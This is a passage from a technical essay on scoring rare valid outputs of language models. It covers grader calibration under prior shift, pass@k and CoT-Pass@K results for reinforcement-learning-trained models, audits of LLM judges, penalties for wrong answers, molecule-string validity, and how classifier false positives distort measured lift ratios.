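The invalid examples largely determine what the classifier learns. If they are valid answers with their words shuffled, the classifier can separate the two sets by detecting bad grammar. That training would not teach it to reject answer D in the summer example, "The Earth's axis leans further over in summer than in winter", which is fluent but false. To learn to reject D, it needs false examples that read as well as the true ones.

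Adversarial examples are closer to this, but they cover only the tricks their makers thought of. Human-labelled outputs from the evaluated model would contain its actual mistakes, but a training set older than the model can't include those outputs.

### Using the score as a weight or applying a cutoff

The two ways of using a classifier's scores can give quite different lifts. Suppose that the rare outputs fall into two groups, with these invented probabilities:

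| Group | Score | Reference model | Evaluated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly good | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Doubtful | 0.4 | 0.03 | 0.40 |

With the scores as weights, the reference mass is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.03 and the evaluated model's mass is 0.25, so the lift ratio is 8.3. A cutoff of 0.5 keeps only the first group and gives a ratio of 5, while a cutoff of 0.3 counts both groups in full and gives 10.

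If the scores are calibrated on the rare outputs of both models, the weighted masses equal the true valid masses and 8.3 is the correct ratio. The higher cutoff excludes the valid outputs in the doubtful group, and the lower one counts the invalid outputs in that group as valid.

However, the weighted version depends much more on the accuracy of the middling scores. Suppose that only 5% of the evaluated model's doubtful outputs are valid, rather than 40%, and that the other scores are correct. The evaluated model's true valid mass is then 0.11 and the true ratio is 3.7. The cutoff of 0.5 still gives 5, which is closer than the weighted version's 8.3. A tester can use the same graded samples to calculate the lift with weights and with several cutoffs, which takes little extra work. If the results differ widely, the lift depends on the doubtful outputs, which people should check first.

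### Calibration depends on which outputs are graded

A grader is calibrated on a distribution $Q$ of outputs if, for every score $s$ that it gives,

$$\Pr_Q(\text{valid} \mid \text{score} = s) = s$$

A classifier can be calibrated on one model's outputs and badly miscalibrated on another's. In the summer example, only answers B, C and D are rare. Suppose a classifier scores all three at 0.8 because they are all fluent. The reference model gives them a total probability of 0.05, of which 0.04 belongs to the valid answers B and C. The valid share is therefore 80%, which matches the classifier's score. The evaluated model gives the three answers a total probability of 0.60, of which only 0.30, or 50%, is valid. The measured lift ratio would be (0.8 × 0.60)/(0.8 × 0.05) = 12, instead of the correct 0.30/0.04 = 7.5.

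Calibration also fails when the share of valid outputs differs from the share in the training set. Training sets often contain equal numbers of valid and invalid examples, while a reference model may produce a valid output only once in 500 attempts on a hard prompt. Let $\pi$ be the valid share in the training set and $\pi'$ the share among the outputs to be graded. The corrected score is

$$s' = \frac{s\,\dfrac{\pi'}{\pi}}{s\,\dfrac{\pi'}{\pi} + (1-s)\,\dfrac{1-\pi'}{1-\pi}}$$

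Statisticians call a change in the share of each class prior shift. This adjustment for it is easier to follow with odds. In a balanced training set, a calibrated score of 0.8 means four valid outputs for every invalid one with that score, so valid outputs receive this score four times as often as invalid ones. If only 0.2% of the outputs to be graded are valid, there are 499 invalid outputs for every valid one. The odds at this score then fall from 4 to 4/499, and the corrected score is about 0.008.

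| Share of valid outputs | Corrected value of a score of 0.8 | Corrected value of a score of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| 5% | 0.17 | 0.84 |
| 1% | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| 0.2% | 0.008 | 0.17 |

When 0.2% of outputs are valid, an output needs a raw score of 0.998 to have a 50% chance of being valid. A cutoff of 0.5 or 0.8, which looks reasonable on the training set, could accept far more invalid outputs than valid ones.

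The formula assumes that valid outputs look like the valid training examples and invalid outputs look like the invalid ones. This assumption easily fails when the invalid training examples are artificially corrupted. If a model's real mistakes are more convincing than the corrupted examples, the mistakes receive high scores more often, and the true value of a score of 0.8 is even lower than 0.008.

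The two models in a comparison usually need different corrections. If 20% of the evaluated model's rare outputs are valid and 0.2% of the reference model's are, a raw score of 0.8 should be corrected to 0.5 for the evaluated model and 0.008 for the reference model. Using 0.8 for both would inflate the reference model's mass at that score by a factor of 100 and the evaluated model's by only 1.6, which would lower the lift.

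### Correct answers and sound reasoning

Which of two models scores higher can depend on the criterion for validity, as it has in the dispute over whether reinforcement learning with program-checked answers gives a model new abilities or only makes its existing ones more reliable.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared trained models with the models they came from. For mathematics they used three sizes of Qwen2.5 and one Llama model, and counted an attempt as a success if its final answer was correct. They sampled $n$ responses to each problem, usually 128 or 1,024. If $c$ of them were correct, they estimated pass@k for the problem as

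$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the probability that $k$ responses drawn from the $n$ are all wrong. The trained models did better in a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as $k$ grew. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems from 2024 at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

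As on the training problems, pass@256 fell on a separate test set from the Omni-MATH benchmark, from 69.1% for Qwen2.5-7B to 63.9% after 450 training steps. Pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 28.3%.

Lucky guesses could explain part of the base models' advantage. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues removed 12 of the 30 AIME problems because the 7-billion-parameter base model could occasionally answer them correctly without writing out any reasoning. The results on the remaining 18 were similar.

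They also read the reasoning for problems that a model had solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On the school-level benchmark GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the filtered AIME set, the base model had one for 5 of 6 problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for 4 of 6. These checks suggest the base model could find sound solutions to most of the hard problems it solved, but the AIME sample is very small.

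Wen and colleagues changed the criterion. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts a response only if its final answer is correct and a judge also accepts the chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes before its answer. They replaced $c$ in the formula with $D$, the number of responses that meet both conditions:

$$\text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-D}{K}}{\binom{n}{K}}$$

Suppose a model gives 64 responses to a problem, 8 of them with the correct answer, and the judge accepts the reasoning in 2 of those 8. At 16 attempts, ordinary Pass@K is 91% and CoT-Pass@K is 44%. At 64 attempts both are 100%, because each requires only one success. With many attempts, even a low false positive rate matters. If the judge accepts 10% of flawed solutions, it has an 88% chance of accepting at least one of 20 responses that reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning.

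Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a model trained from it, on five sets of mathematics problems. Under the ordinary measure, the base model caught up with the trained model or overtook it as the number of attempts grew. Under CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead on the AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The gap was especially large for the 2025 competition, which took place after the base model's training data ended. The gap was less apparent on two easier sets, where the base model soon found acceptable solutions, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

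The two criteria also give different lifts. If every correct response counts as rare, the lift ratio under the stricter criterion is

$$\text{ratio for sound solutions} = \text{ratio for correct answers} \times \frac{\text{sound share of } G\text{'s correct answers}}{\text{sound share of the reference's correct answers}}$$

Suppose a base model answers a problem correctly in 4% of attempts and the trained model does so in 40%. The reasoning is sound in a quarter of the base model's correct answers and three quarters of the trained model's. The ratio of the trained model's rate to the base model's is then 10 for correct answers and 30 for correct answers with sound reasoning. If the same share of each model's correct answers had sound reasoning, both ratios would be 10, however low that share was.

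Training on final answers can make reasoning sounder even when the reward depends only on the answer. Wen and colleagues prove this under the assumption that sound reasoning leads to a correct answer more often than flawed reasoning does. Suppose 20% of a model's solutions are sound, and sound solutions reach the correct answer 90% of the time and flawed ones 10%. The average reward is 0.26, so sound solutions earn more than average and flawed ones less, and training makes the sound ones more probable. Wen and colleagues accept that the assumption can fail when a model habitually uses flawed reasoning that happens to give correct answers. After 180 steps of their own training run, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but the judge still found flaws in a substantial fraction of those responses.

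### Testing the judge

The result for CoT-Pass@K depends on whether the judge can recognise flawed reasoning. Wen and colleagues checked some of its verdicts by hand on the hardest problems and name their reliance on it as a key limitation. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested that judge and two larger ones. They took 720 correctly answered solutions by two newer models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, to problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese. They made four altered copies of each solution, one with each of these edits:

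- Change one number in the middle of the reasoning and keep the correct answer.
- Delete the last quarter of the reasoning and put the correct answer back at the end.
- Change only the final answer.
- Replace the correct answer with the same wrong number wherever it appears, so that the reasoning seems to support it.

Each judge assessed every version three times, and the majority decided. Changing a number in the reasoning had almost no effect on the share of solutions that they accepted:

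| Judge | Original solutions | One number changed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 93% | 93% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 98% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, used by Wen and colleagues | 90% | 92% |

Deleting the last quarter of the reasoning also made little difference. The two larger judges rejected far more solutions when only the final answer was wrong, but rejected fewer when the reasoning agreed with the wrong answer. The judge that Wen and colleagues used also accepted most of the wrong answers.

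A judge that responds mainly to the final answer adds little to CoT-Pass@K, because the measure has already excluded every response with a wrong answer. This helps explain why Taşaltı and colleagues found an average difference between pass@K and CoT-Pass@K of only 4.1 percentage points for newer models, compared with 19.7 points for the older Qwen2.5 models. In one test, raising the limit on response length increased pass@64 by more than 50 points, while the difference between the measures stayed at zero.

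The audit doesn't refute the finding about Qwen2.5-32B. A single altered number in a long solution is a smaller fault than the wrong counting method in the octagon problem, and none of the four edits introduced a wrong method. The difference of 19.7 points also shows that judges rejected many of the older models' solutions. But given the audit, it is unclear how many of those rejections were for real errors. The judges may also have objected to short or untidy reasoning, which would favour a trained model that writes out its steps more fully.

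### Evidence from code and later studies

Some of the evidence does not depend on a language model's judgment. Yue and colleagues repeated their comparison on programming problems because they considered it nearly impossible to pass all the unit tests by guessing. The starting models again overtook the trained ones with enough attempts. On a stretch of about 50 problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including 19 that both solved. Lucky final answers can't easily explain this result, though weak tests could. Wen and colleagues cite a conflicting study in which a different trained model kept its lead on a later version of the benchmark.

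*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) avoids the guessing problem with Cover@τ, the share of problems on which at least a fraction τ of a model's responses are correct. With τ at 5%, a model that guesses an AIME answer correctly once in 1,000 attempts gets no credit for that problem. Cover@τ ranks popular training methods differently than pass@1 does. Cover@τ still doesn't check the reasoning, so a model that reliably reaches the right answer by a bad method gets full credit.

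Two studies suggest that the average pass@k can obscure gains on some problems and losses on others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that training made some problems solvable that the base model had failed in 256 attempts, but made a larger number unsolvable. Training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports that the important losses occur on problems that the base model can solve with repeated attempts, but not reliably.

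The outcome also depends on the training method. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. In that method, a teacher guides the model on problems near or beyond its limit, so the new solutions may come partly from the teacher's guidance. Yue and colleagues had found that a model trained on a stronger model's solutions could outperform its base model at every number of attempts.

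## How the metric treats invalid outputs that are probable

An output that the grader correctly marks as invalid has weight zero in validity-weighted lift. Because the weight is never negative, an invalid output lowers a model's lift only by taking up probability that could have gone to rare valid outputs. A model can therefore produce invalid outputs more often than its reference and still have a high lift.

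### Common mistakes and new ones

Neither of the two false answers in the summer example counts toward the lift, but for different reasons. Answer E, that the Earth is nearer to the Sun in summer, is common under the reference model, with a probability of 0.25, so its validity score doesn't matter. The evaluated model gives E only 0.10, but making this mistake less often doesn't in itself raise the lift. If the model moved a probability of 0.20 from A, which is also common, to E, the share of valid outputs would fall from 0.60 to 0.40 and the lift would still be 6.5.

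Answer D, that the Earth's axis leans further over in summer, has a reference probability of 0.01. It counts as rare, so only its validity score of 0 keeps it out of the sum. The evaluated model gives D a probability of 0.30. Moving all of this to the ordinary valid answer A would make the model much more reliable without changing its lift:

| Model | Share of valid outputs | Rare valid mass | Lift |
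|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.74 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Evaluated model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 6.5 |
| Altered model, with D's 0.30 moved to A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 6.5 |

Moving the 0.30 to C instead would double the rare valid mass and raise the lift to 14.

Chattopadhyay writes that the weighted measure "penalizes entropy inflation" (entropy is how widely a model spreads its probability) because rare invalid outputs get little or no weight. This is true only in the sense that probability assigned to invalid outputs is unavailable for valid ones. If a share $I$ of a model's outputs is invalid, its lift can be at most $(1-I)/Z_0 - 1$. This limit is 14 for the evaluated model and 21.5 for the altered one, and neither model's lift is close to its limit. With a reference mass $Z_0$ of 0.001, a model whose outputs are invalid 99% of the time can still have a lift of 9.

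Invalid outputs lower the lift when every output counts as rare, which happens when outputs are long and the cutoff is fixed. If every output counted as rare in the summer example, the lift would be −0.19 for the evaluated model and 0.22 for the altered one.

### Guessing

If the grader scores "I don't know" as 0, the lift treats it the same as a false answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that such scoring encourages models to guess. When a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns none, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". They also asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

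Lift can heavily reward such guessing. Suppose neither model has any information about a person's birthday. The reference model outputs "I don't know" 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise outputs one of 365 dates at random. The evaluated model always outputs a random date. It gives the correct date a probability of 1 in 365, compared with 1 in 365,000 for the reference model, so its lift is 999 even though it is wrong in 364 of 365 attempts.

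Scoring "I don't know" as valid causes a different problem, because a model can then raise its lift ratio by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues include "I don't know Zdan's birthday" among their examples of valid outputs, and a classifier trained on such examples might give any refusal a score of 1. Suppose that, in the summer example, the reference model moves 0.01 of its probability from A to "I don't know", and the evaluated model says "I don't know" instead of D. The lift ratio would rise from 7.5 to 0.60/0.05 = 12. A tester can avoid this by giving refusals a weight of zero and reporting their share separately.

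### Subtracting points for errors

A signed score subtracts points for invalid outputs. Kalai and colleagues propose that each test question state a confidence threshold $t$. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. For a model that is right with probability $p$, the expected score from answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 0.5 and 9 for a threshold of 0.9. For 0.75 the formula gives 3, although the September 2025 paper prints 2.

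The same rule can score a whole output distribution. The signed score is $V - \lambda I$, where $V$ is the share of valid outputs, $I$ is the share of invalid outputs and $\lambda$ is the penalty. The last row below shows a version of the evaluated model that outputs "I don't know" instead of D.

| Model | Valid | Invalid | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.48 | −0.04 | −1.60 |
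| Evaluated model | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| Altered model | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Evaluated model, "I don't know" for D | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.30 |

The signed score separates the evaluated model from the altered one, which the lift could not do, and puts the evaluated model below the reference. For models that always answer, the size of the penalty doesn't affect the ranking, because the score is then $(V-t)/(1-t)$ and depends only on the share of valid outputs. The size of the penalty does matter when a model can abstain. With no penalty, the model in the last row scores 0.60 and the reference scores 0.74, but with a penalty of 1 the model scores slightly higher than the reference.

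Choosing the penalty means deciding how many correct answers make up for one false answer. Kalai and colleagues say the ideal penalty might reflect the likely harm of an error, but this is impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They therefore suggest stating the threshold in the question, even if the number is somewhat arbitrary.

A signed score doesn't account for rarity, so it can't replace the lift. A model that always gave answer A would have a perfect signed score of 1 but the lowest possible lift, −1.

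### Why a signed score needs a difference

Dividing by the reference model's score works in the original lift formula because the reference mass is always positive. With the penalty added, that score can be zero or negative, so the division can fail.

With a penalty of 3, the evaluated model scores −0.60 and the reference scores −0.04. Their ratio is 15, which would normally mean a large improvement, but the evaluated model is much worse. The altered model scores 0.60, so its ratio is −15 even though it is much better than the reference. At a threshold of 0.74, the reference scores exactly zero and the ratio is undefined. Applying the penalty only to rare outputs doesn't help, because the reference then scores 0.04 minus 0.01 times the penalty, which is zero when the penalty is 4.

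Subtracting the reference model's score avoids this problem. With a penalty of 1, the difference is −0.28 for the evaluated model and 0.32 for the altered one. With a penalty of 3, the differences are −0.56 and 0.64. The sign is right in each case. However, the difference stays small when a small probability increases by a large factor. If a model raises the probability of a valid answer from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100 but the difference is only 0.0099. A tester who wants to measure both rare valid outputs and errors should report the lift and the signed difference separately.

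### A benchmark that penalises wrong answers

At least one current benchmark uses a signed score with a penalty of 1. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, tested models on 6,000 factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models had no search tools, and their instructions said that it was better to abstain than to answer wrongly. A language model with the reference answers then sorted the responses into $c$ correct, $p$ partially correct, $i$ incorrect and $a$ not attempted. The score is

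$$100 \times \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

Only three of the 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8. A model that refused every question would have scored zero and come fourth, which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

Scores were much higher by October 2026. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The two versions are not directly comparable, but the change of questions does not explain the rise, because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

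Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, 68%, and its score of 46 implies that it answered about 22% wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon gave a wrong answer to 11% of the questions that it did not get right, which, combined with its score, implies about 59% correct and 5% wrong. Fable would lead by about 9 points with no penalty, but would trail roughly 45 to 2 with a penalty of 3.

Artificial Analysis gives zero credit instead of a penalty in its version of a legal benchmark by the company Harvey. A document that contains a serious fabrication earns nothing, even if it meets every criterion.

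### The temperature test

Chattopadhyay proposes the predicted peak in lift at an intermediate temperature as a negative control, to check that the measure doesn't just reward randomness. Entropy should keep rising with temperature after the lift starts to fall. The preprint doesn't include this test, but it would be simple. A tester would sample the evaluated model at several temperatures, keeping the reference model, the grader and the rarity cutoff fixed, and compare the lift with the entropy.

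In the summer example, let the probability of each answer at temperature $T$ be proportional to $P_G^{1/T}$. (Real models apply temperature to each token, not to whole answers.) With only the five answers, the lift does not peak. At very high temperatures, all five become almost equally likely, the combined probability of B and C approaches 0.4, and the lift approaches 9.

The peak appears once there are many invalid strings. Suppose the model can also write 10,000 nonsense strings, each with a probability of one in ten million at temperature 1.

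| Temperature | Share of valid outputs | Probability of B and C | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54% | 0.07 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 61% | 0.25 | 5.4 |
| 1.0 | 60% | 0.30 | 6.5 |
| 1.2 | 59% | 0.31 | 6.7 |
| 2.0 | 24% | 0.14 | 2.4 |
| 3.0 | 3% | 0.02 | −0.5 |

Low temperature gives valid outputs only if the model's most probable answers are valid. Here D is as probable as A, so at a temperature of 0.1 almost half of the outputs are false.

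The test also doesn't distinguish a good grader from one that accepts fluent falsehoods. If the grader gave D full credit, the lift would still peak at about 11 near a temperature of 0.5 and fall to −0.3 at a temperature of 3. A peak would show only that the grader rejects nonsense, which is much easier than rejecting D.

### The entropy charge for false positives

The preprint does attach a cost to invalid outcomes elsewhere, in its theory of physical agents. In that theory, an agent identifies the futures that it takes to be rare and valid and makes them more likely. Chattopadhyay considers an agent that finds all the rare valid futures but also includes some invalid ones by mistake. It makes every future in its set more likely by the same factor $\alpha$. If the mistaken futures have a total reference probability of $p_{\text{err}}$, the average charge per trial is

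$$\alpha\, k_B\, p_{\text{err}} \log\frac{1}{p_{\text{err}}}$$

where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, which converts the result into physical units of entropy. The charge draws on Landauer's principle, that erasing information has a minimum thermodynamic cost, and stands for the cost of correcting or erasing the agent's mistakes.

The charge does not affect the lift, which is $\alpha - 1$ for any value of $p_{\text{err}}$. If a model made B, C and D each 7.5 times as likely as under the reference, its lift would be 6.5, and D would add a charge of about 0.35 $k_B$. If the model left D's probability unchanged, the charge would disappear and the lift would still be 6.5.

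Subtracting the charge from the lift would make little sense, since the lift is a unitless ratio and the charge is an entropy. The charge also depends on the assumed method of erasure. An alternative in the preprint's appendix bases the charge on how probable the mistakes are after the agent has acted, which would reduce it for D to about 0.19 $k_B$. Neither version of the charge measures the harm a false answer does to a reader.

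### Invalid molecule strings

In some fields an invalid output does little harm because a program can recognise it and discard it. Chemists often write molecules as strings in a notation called SMILES, in which `CCO` is ethanol. A language model trained on these strings can propose new molecules, but some of its outputs don't describe any molecule. For example, `C1CC` opens a ring and never closes it. In another notation, SELFIES, every string corresponds to a valid molecule.

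Michael Skinnider argued in a 2024 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that invalid SMILES strings are useful. According to Ludwig Cancer Research's *Ludwig Link*, he found that the model tends to assign them a low likelihood, so discarding them also removes many of its poorer samples. Forcing every output to be valid made learning harder and restricted the range of molecules the model explored.

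Later work partly supports him. Tao, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Make Large Language Models Generate 100% Valid Molecules?*, found that general language models did worse with SELFIES than with SMILES. *PROFIS*, a method for designing compounds aimed at a chosen biological target, produced molecules less like typical drugs when it used SELFIES. Many had strained or unexpectedly large rings, or long chains of carbon atoms. With the other notations, the method had a moderately low validity rate, so it needed more attempts.

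Other researchers repair invalid strings instead of discarding them. Tao and colleagues convert each string into SELFIES and back, which removes broken syntax and impossible chemical bonds. *ChemFixer* (2025) cites Skinnider's result but still corrects invalid molecules, to reach compounds the generator would otherwise miss. It warns that a corrector trained on artificially inserted errors may not preserve the range of molecules the generator has learned.

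Discarding invalid outputs can give a different result from scoring them as zero. *Transformer-based molecular fragment prediction using SMILES and DeepSMILES representations* compared SMILES with DeepSMILES, a variant that simplifies the notation for rings and branches. The test scored each predicted fragment of a molecule from 0 to 1 by how closely it resembled the correct one. Valid predictions averaged 0.67 for SMILES and 0.66 for DeepSMILES, but only 43.5% of the SMILES predictions were valid, compared with 54.2% for DeepSMILES. Counting each invalid prediction as zero therefore gives averages of about 0.29 for SMILES and 0.36 for DeepSMILES.

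The same choice affects the lift. If a tester discarded both models' invalid outputs in the summer example and rescaled the remaining probabilities, the lift ratio would rise from 7.5 to 7.5 × 0.74/0.60 = 9.25, because the evaluated model assigns more probability to invalid outputs. This would be a fair comparison for molecules, where a parser can reject a malformed string with little computation and the tester only has to sample again. But a string that passes the parser may still describe a useless compound, and *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery* treats validity as a minimum requirement. In the summer example, no parser can reject answer D, so someone who asked the evaluated model about summer would receive that false explanation three times in ten.

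## How classifier errors change the measured lift

Giving half credit to the false answer D raised the lift ratio in the summer example from 7.5 to 10. A grader's mistakes can also lower the ratio, and they distort it most on prompts where the reference model almost never produces a valid output. On such a prompt, a grader that accepts 2% of invalid outputs can reduce a true ratio of 50 to a measured ratio of 5.

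### The measured ratio

Let $a_0$ be the reference model's total probability for rare valid outputs and $b_0$ its total probability for rare invalid ones. Let $a_G$ and $b_G$ be the same two totals for the evaluated model. The true lift ratio is $a_G/a_0$.

Suppose the grader gives only 0 or 1. On a model's rare outputs it has sensitivity $r$ and false positive rate $f$. With subscripts for the two models, the measured ratio is

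$$\frac{r_G\,a_G + f_G\,b_G}{r_0\,a_0 + f_0\,b_0}$$

If the grader has no false positives and the same sensitivity for both models, the sensitivity cancels and the measured ratio is correct. This holds even for a grader that misses most valid outputs. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* (Cappelleri and Chambers, 2021) shows the same for clinical trials that compare the response rates of two treatments. In its example, a true ratio of 2 was measured as 2 at every sensitivity from 50% to 100%, as long as the test had no false positives.

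False positives don't cancel in this way. Suppose a reference model has a rare valid mass of 0.001 and a rare invalid mass of 0.499, while an evaluated model has 0.05 and 0.45, respectively. The true ratio of their rare valid masses is 50. The grader has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.02 for both models.

| Model | Rare valid mass | Rare invalid mass | Accepted valid | Accepted invalid | Measured mass |
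|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.001 | 0.499 | 0.0009 | 0.00998 | 0.01088 |
| Evaluated | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.045 | 0.009 | 0.054 |

The measured ratio is 0.054/0.01088, or about 5. The grader accepts nearly the same amount of invalid mass from each model. This is a fifth of the valid mass it accepts from the evaluated model, but 11 times the valid mass it accepts from the reference model, because almost all of the reference model's rare outputs are invalid.

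Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that a grader overstates a single model's share of correct answers when the true share is below $f/(f + 1 - r)$ and understates it when the true share is above that. Here the threshold is one in six. Among rare outputs, the valid share is 0.2% for the reference model and 10% for the evaluated model, so the grader overstates both. It overstates the reference model's share by more, reporting 2.2% for the reference model and 10.8% for the evaluated model.

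The same thing happened in a trial of sildenafil (Viagra) that Cappelleri and Chambers reanalysed. A questionnaire score counted 54 of 112 men on the drug and 16 of 115 on placebo as having normal function after 12 weeks, a ratio of about 3.5. An earlier validation study had found that the questionnaire had a sensitivity of 0.97 and a false positive rate of 0.12. With those figures, only about 2.6 of the 16 men on placebo had really responded, and the corrected ratio was 18.8. This correction is very sensitive to the false positive rate, and a rate of 0.10 would give a ratio of about 9.8.

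### Which way the ratio moves

When the grader's error rates are the same for both models, the measured ratio is a weighted average of two ratios:

$$\frac{r\,a_0}{r\,a_0 + f\,b_0}\cdot\frac{a_G}{a_0} \;+\; \frac{f\,b_0}{r\,a_0 + f\,b_0}\cdot\frac{b_G}{b_0}$$

The first is the true lift ratio, and the second is the corresponding ratio for invalid outputs. The weights are the valid and invalid shares of what the grader accepts from the reference model. In the example, the true ratio of 50 has a weight of 8%, and the invalid-output ratio of 0.9 has a weight of 92%.

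The measured ratio therefore lies between the two. If both models give the same total probability to rare outputs, an evaluated model with more valid mass must have less invalid mass, and equal errors always pull a ratio above 1 down towards 1. Epidemiologists know this case well, because every patient in a study group either has the disease or doesn't. Ii, Hiro and Nakazuru (2022), in *Use of diagnostic likelihood ratio of outcome to evaluate misclassification bias*, derive a compact formula for it. Let $R$ be the true ratio, $u$ the valid share of the reference model's rare outputs, and $L = r/f$, which they call the positive diagnostic likelihood ratio. Then

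$$\text{measured ratio} = R + \frac{1-R}{u\,(L-1)+1}$$

In the example, $R$ is 50, $u$ is 0.002 and $L$ is 45, which again gives about 5.

Ii and colleagues compared three validation studies of methods for finding heart attacks in medical records. Two methods had likelihood ratios of about 12, and the third had a likelihood ratio of 446. If the true risk ratio were 2 and the control group's risk were 3%, the first two would understate the risk ratio by about 37% and the third by only 3.5%. In the lift example, even a grader with a likelihood ratio of 446 would give a measured lift of 24 instead of 50, because the reference model's valid share is one-fifteenth of that 3% risk.

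The two models in a lift calculation can give different total probabilities to rare outputs, so equal errors can also raise the measured ratio. In the summer example, D is 30 times as likely under the evaluated model as under the reference model, so giving D any credit moves the measured ratio from 7.5 towards 30. False positives would not change the ratio if valid and invalid outputs became more likely by the same factor. Chattopadhyay assumes this for physical agents, but it may not hold for a language model.

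### Errors that differ between the models

The error rates can also depend on which model wrote the output. Let $c$ be the share of the accepted rare outputs from a model that are really valid. The general rule is then

$$\frac{\text{measured ratio}}{\text{true ratio}} = \frac{r_G}{r_0}\cdot\frac{c_0}{c_G}$$

If the grader's sensitivity is the same for both models, the measured lift is too high when false positives make up a larger share of what the grader accepts from the evaluated model than from the reference model. It is too low when that share is smaller for the evaluated model.

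Suppose the grader in the main example rejects every invalid output from the reference model but accepts 10% of those from the evaluated model. The measured mass is 0.0009 for the reference model and 0.045 + 0.045 = 0.09 for the evaluated model, half of which comes from invalid outputs. The measured ratio is therefore 100, twice the true one.

| False positive rate, reference model | False positive rate, evaluated model | Measured ratio |
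|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 5.0 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 0.10 | 64 |
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 8.3 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 4.1 |

The false-positive rate on the reference model's outputs matters far more here. Raising it from 0 to 0.02 divides the ratio by about 12. Even if the grader accepted every invalid output from the evaluated model and none from the reference model, the ratio would be only 11 times as large.

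Unequal sensitivity multiplies the ratio by $r_G/r_0$ when there are no false positives. A grader that accepts 96% of the evaluated model's valid outputs and 72% of the reference model's overstates the ratio by a third. Unequal sensitivity can also make the ratio too low. *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* reports errors in both directions in simulated vaccine studies. When the test for infection had a sensitivity of 0.975 in vaccinated people and 0.925 in the others, the median estimate of the odds ratio was 9% too high. With the sensitivities swapped, it was 4% too low.

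An error of this size can reverse the sign of the lift when the two models are similar in quality. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from MMLU-Pro. Gemma answered 76.6% correctly and Qwen 71.8%. The judge, Mistral Large, accepted 69.9% of Gemma's solutions and 82.6% of Qwen's. On a separate calibration set, the judge's sensitivity was 0.75 for Gemma and 0.99 for Qwen. If every correct solution counted as rare, Gemma's true lift over Qwen would be 0.07, but the measured lift would be −0.15.

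Fiedler removed the final answer from each solution and asked the judge whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. Some of the rejected solutions may therefore have reached the right answer by luck, so the judge's sensitivity to sound reasoning could be higher than these figures. But the reversal also appeared with a second judge, Gemma 4 31B.

### The highest ratio a grader can show

As the reference model's valid mass approaches zero, the true ratio grows without limit, but the measured ratio stays bounded because false positives keep its denominator above $f_0 b_0$. The next table varies only the reference model's valid mass in the main example, keeping that model's total rare mass at 0.5.

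| Reference model's valid mass | True ratio | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 | 2.9 |
| 0.001 | 50 | 5.0 |
| 0.0001 | 500 | 5.35 |
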